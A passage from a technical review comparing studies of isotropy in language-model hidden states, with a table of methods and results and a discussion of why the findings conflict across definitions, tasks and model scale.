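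| nGPT | length | all vectors, from scratch | no | 1.3 to 20 times fewer tokens |
| GeoLAN | mean and variance (intended) | all hidden states, further training | no | mixed |
| Mickus and Attieh | variance (through classification) | word and sentence vectors | no | not measured |
| Rudman and Eickhoff | variance | all hidden states, fine-tuning | yes | often better with lower isotropy |

Studies disagree partly because some use "isotropy" to describe the mean and others use it to describe the variance. According to Mickus and Attieh, most of the evidence in favour of isotropy relies on unsuitable measures.

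Whether isotropy helps also depends on the task. Much of the older evidence in its favor comes from comparing words or sentences by cosine. Correcting the vectors improves these comparisons but doesn't change the model or its predictions. Mickus and Attieh add that such tasks need graded similarities, which tight clusters disrupt, whereas classification benefits from clusters.

The number of classes may explain the sharpest conflict. Rudman and Eickhoff found that lowering isotropy helped, but Meyer and Buys tried the same method with the sign reversed and found no benefit. Classification tasks usually have only a few labels, so training tends to concentrate the variance in a few directions, and lowering isotropy helps it do so. Meyer and Buys continued training on next-token prediction, which has tens of thousands of classes and doesn't need low dimension in the same way. The studies also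 used different kinds of models and applied the penalty to different layers, so this explanation needs a direct test.

In the studies that changed the mean, the effects shrink as models get larger and train longer. The push-away loss helped a small model early in training, and Coupled Adam improved small models more than large ones. The cosine penalty did almost nothing for models that had already trained on a lot of text. None of these three experiments directly removed the cone from the middle layers, where it is usually narrowest. To find out whether that cone makes a model worse, researchers would have to train two models from scratch, penalise the shared component in every layer of one, and tune the learning rate separately for each.
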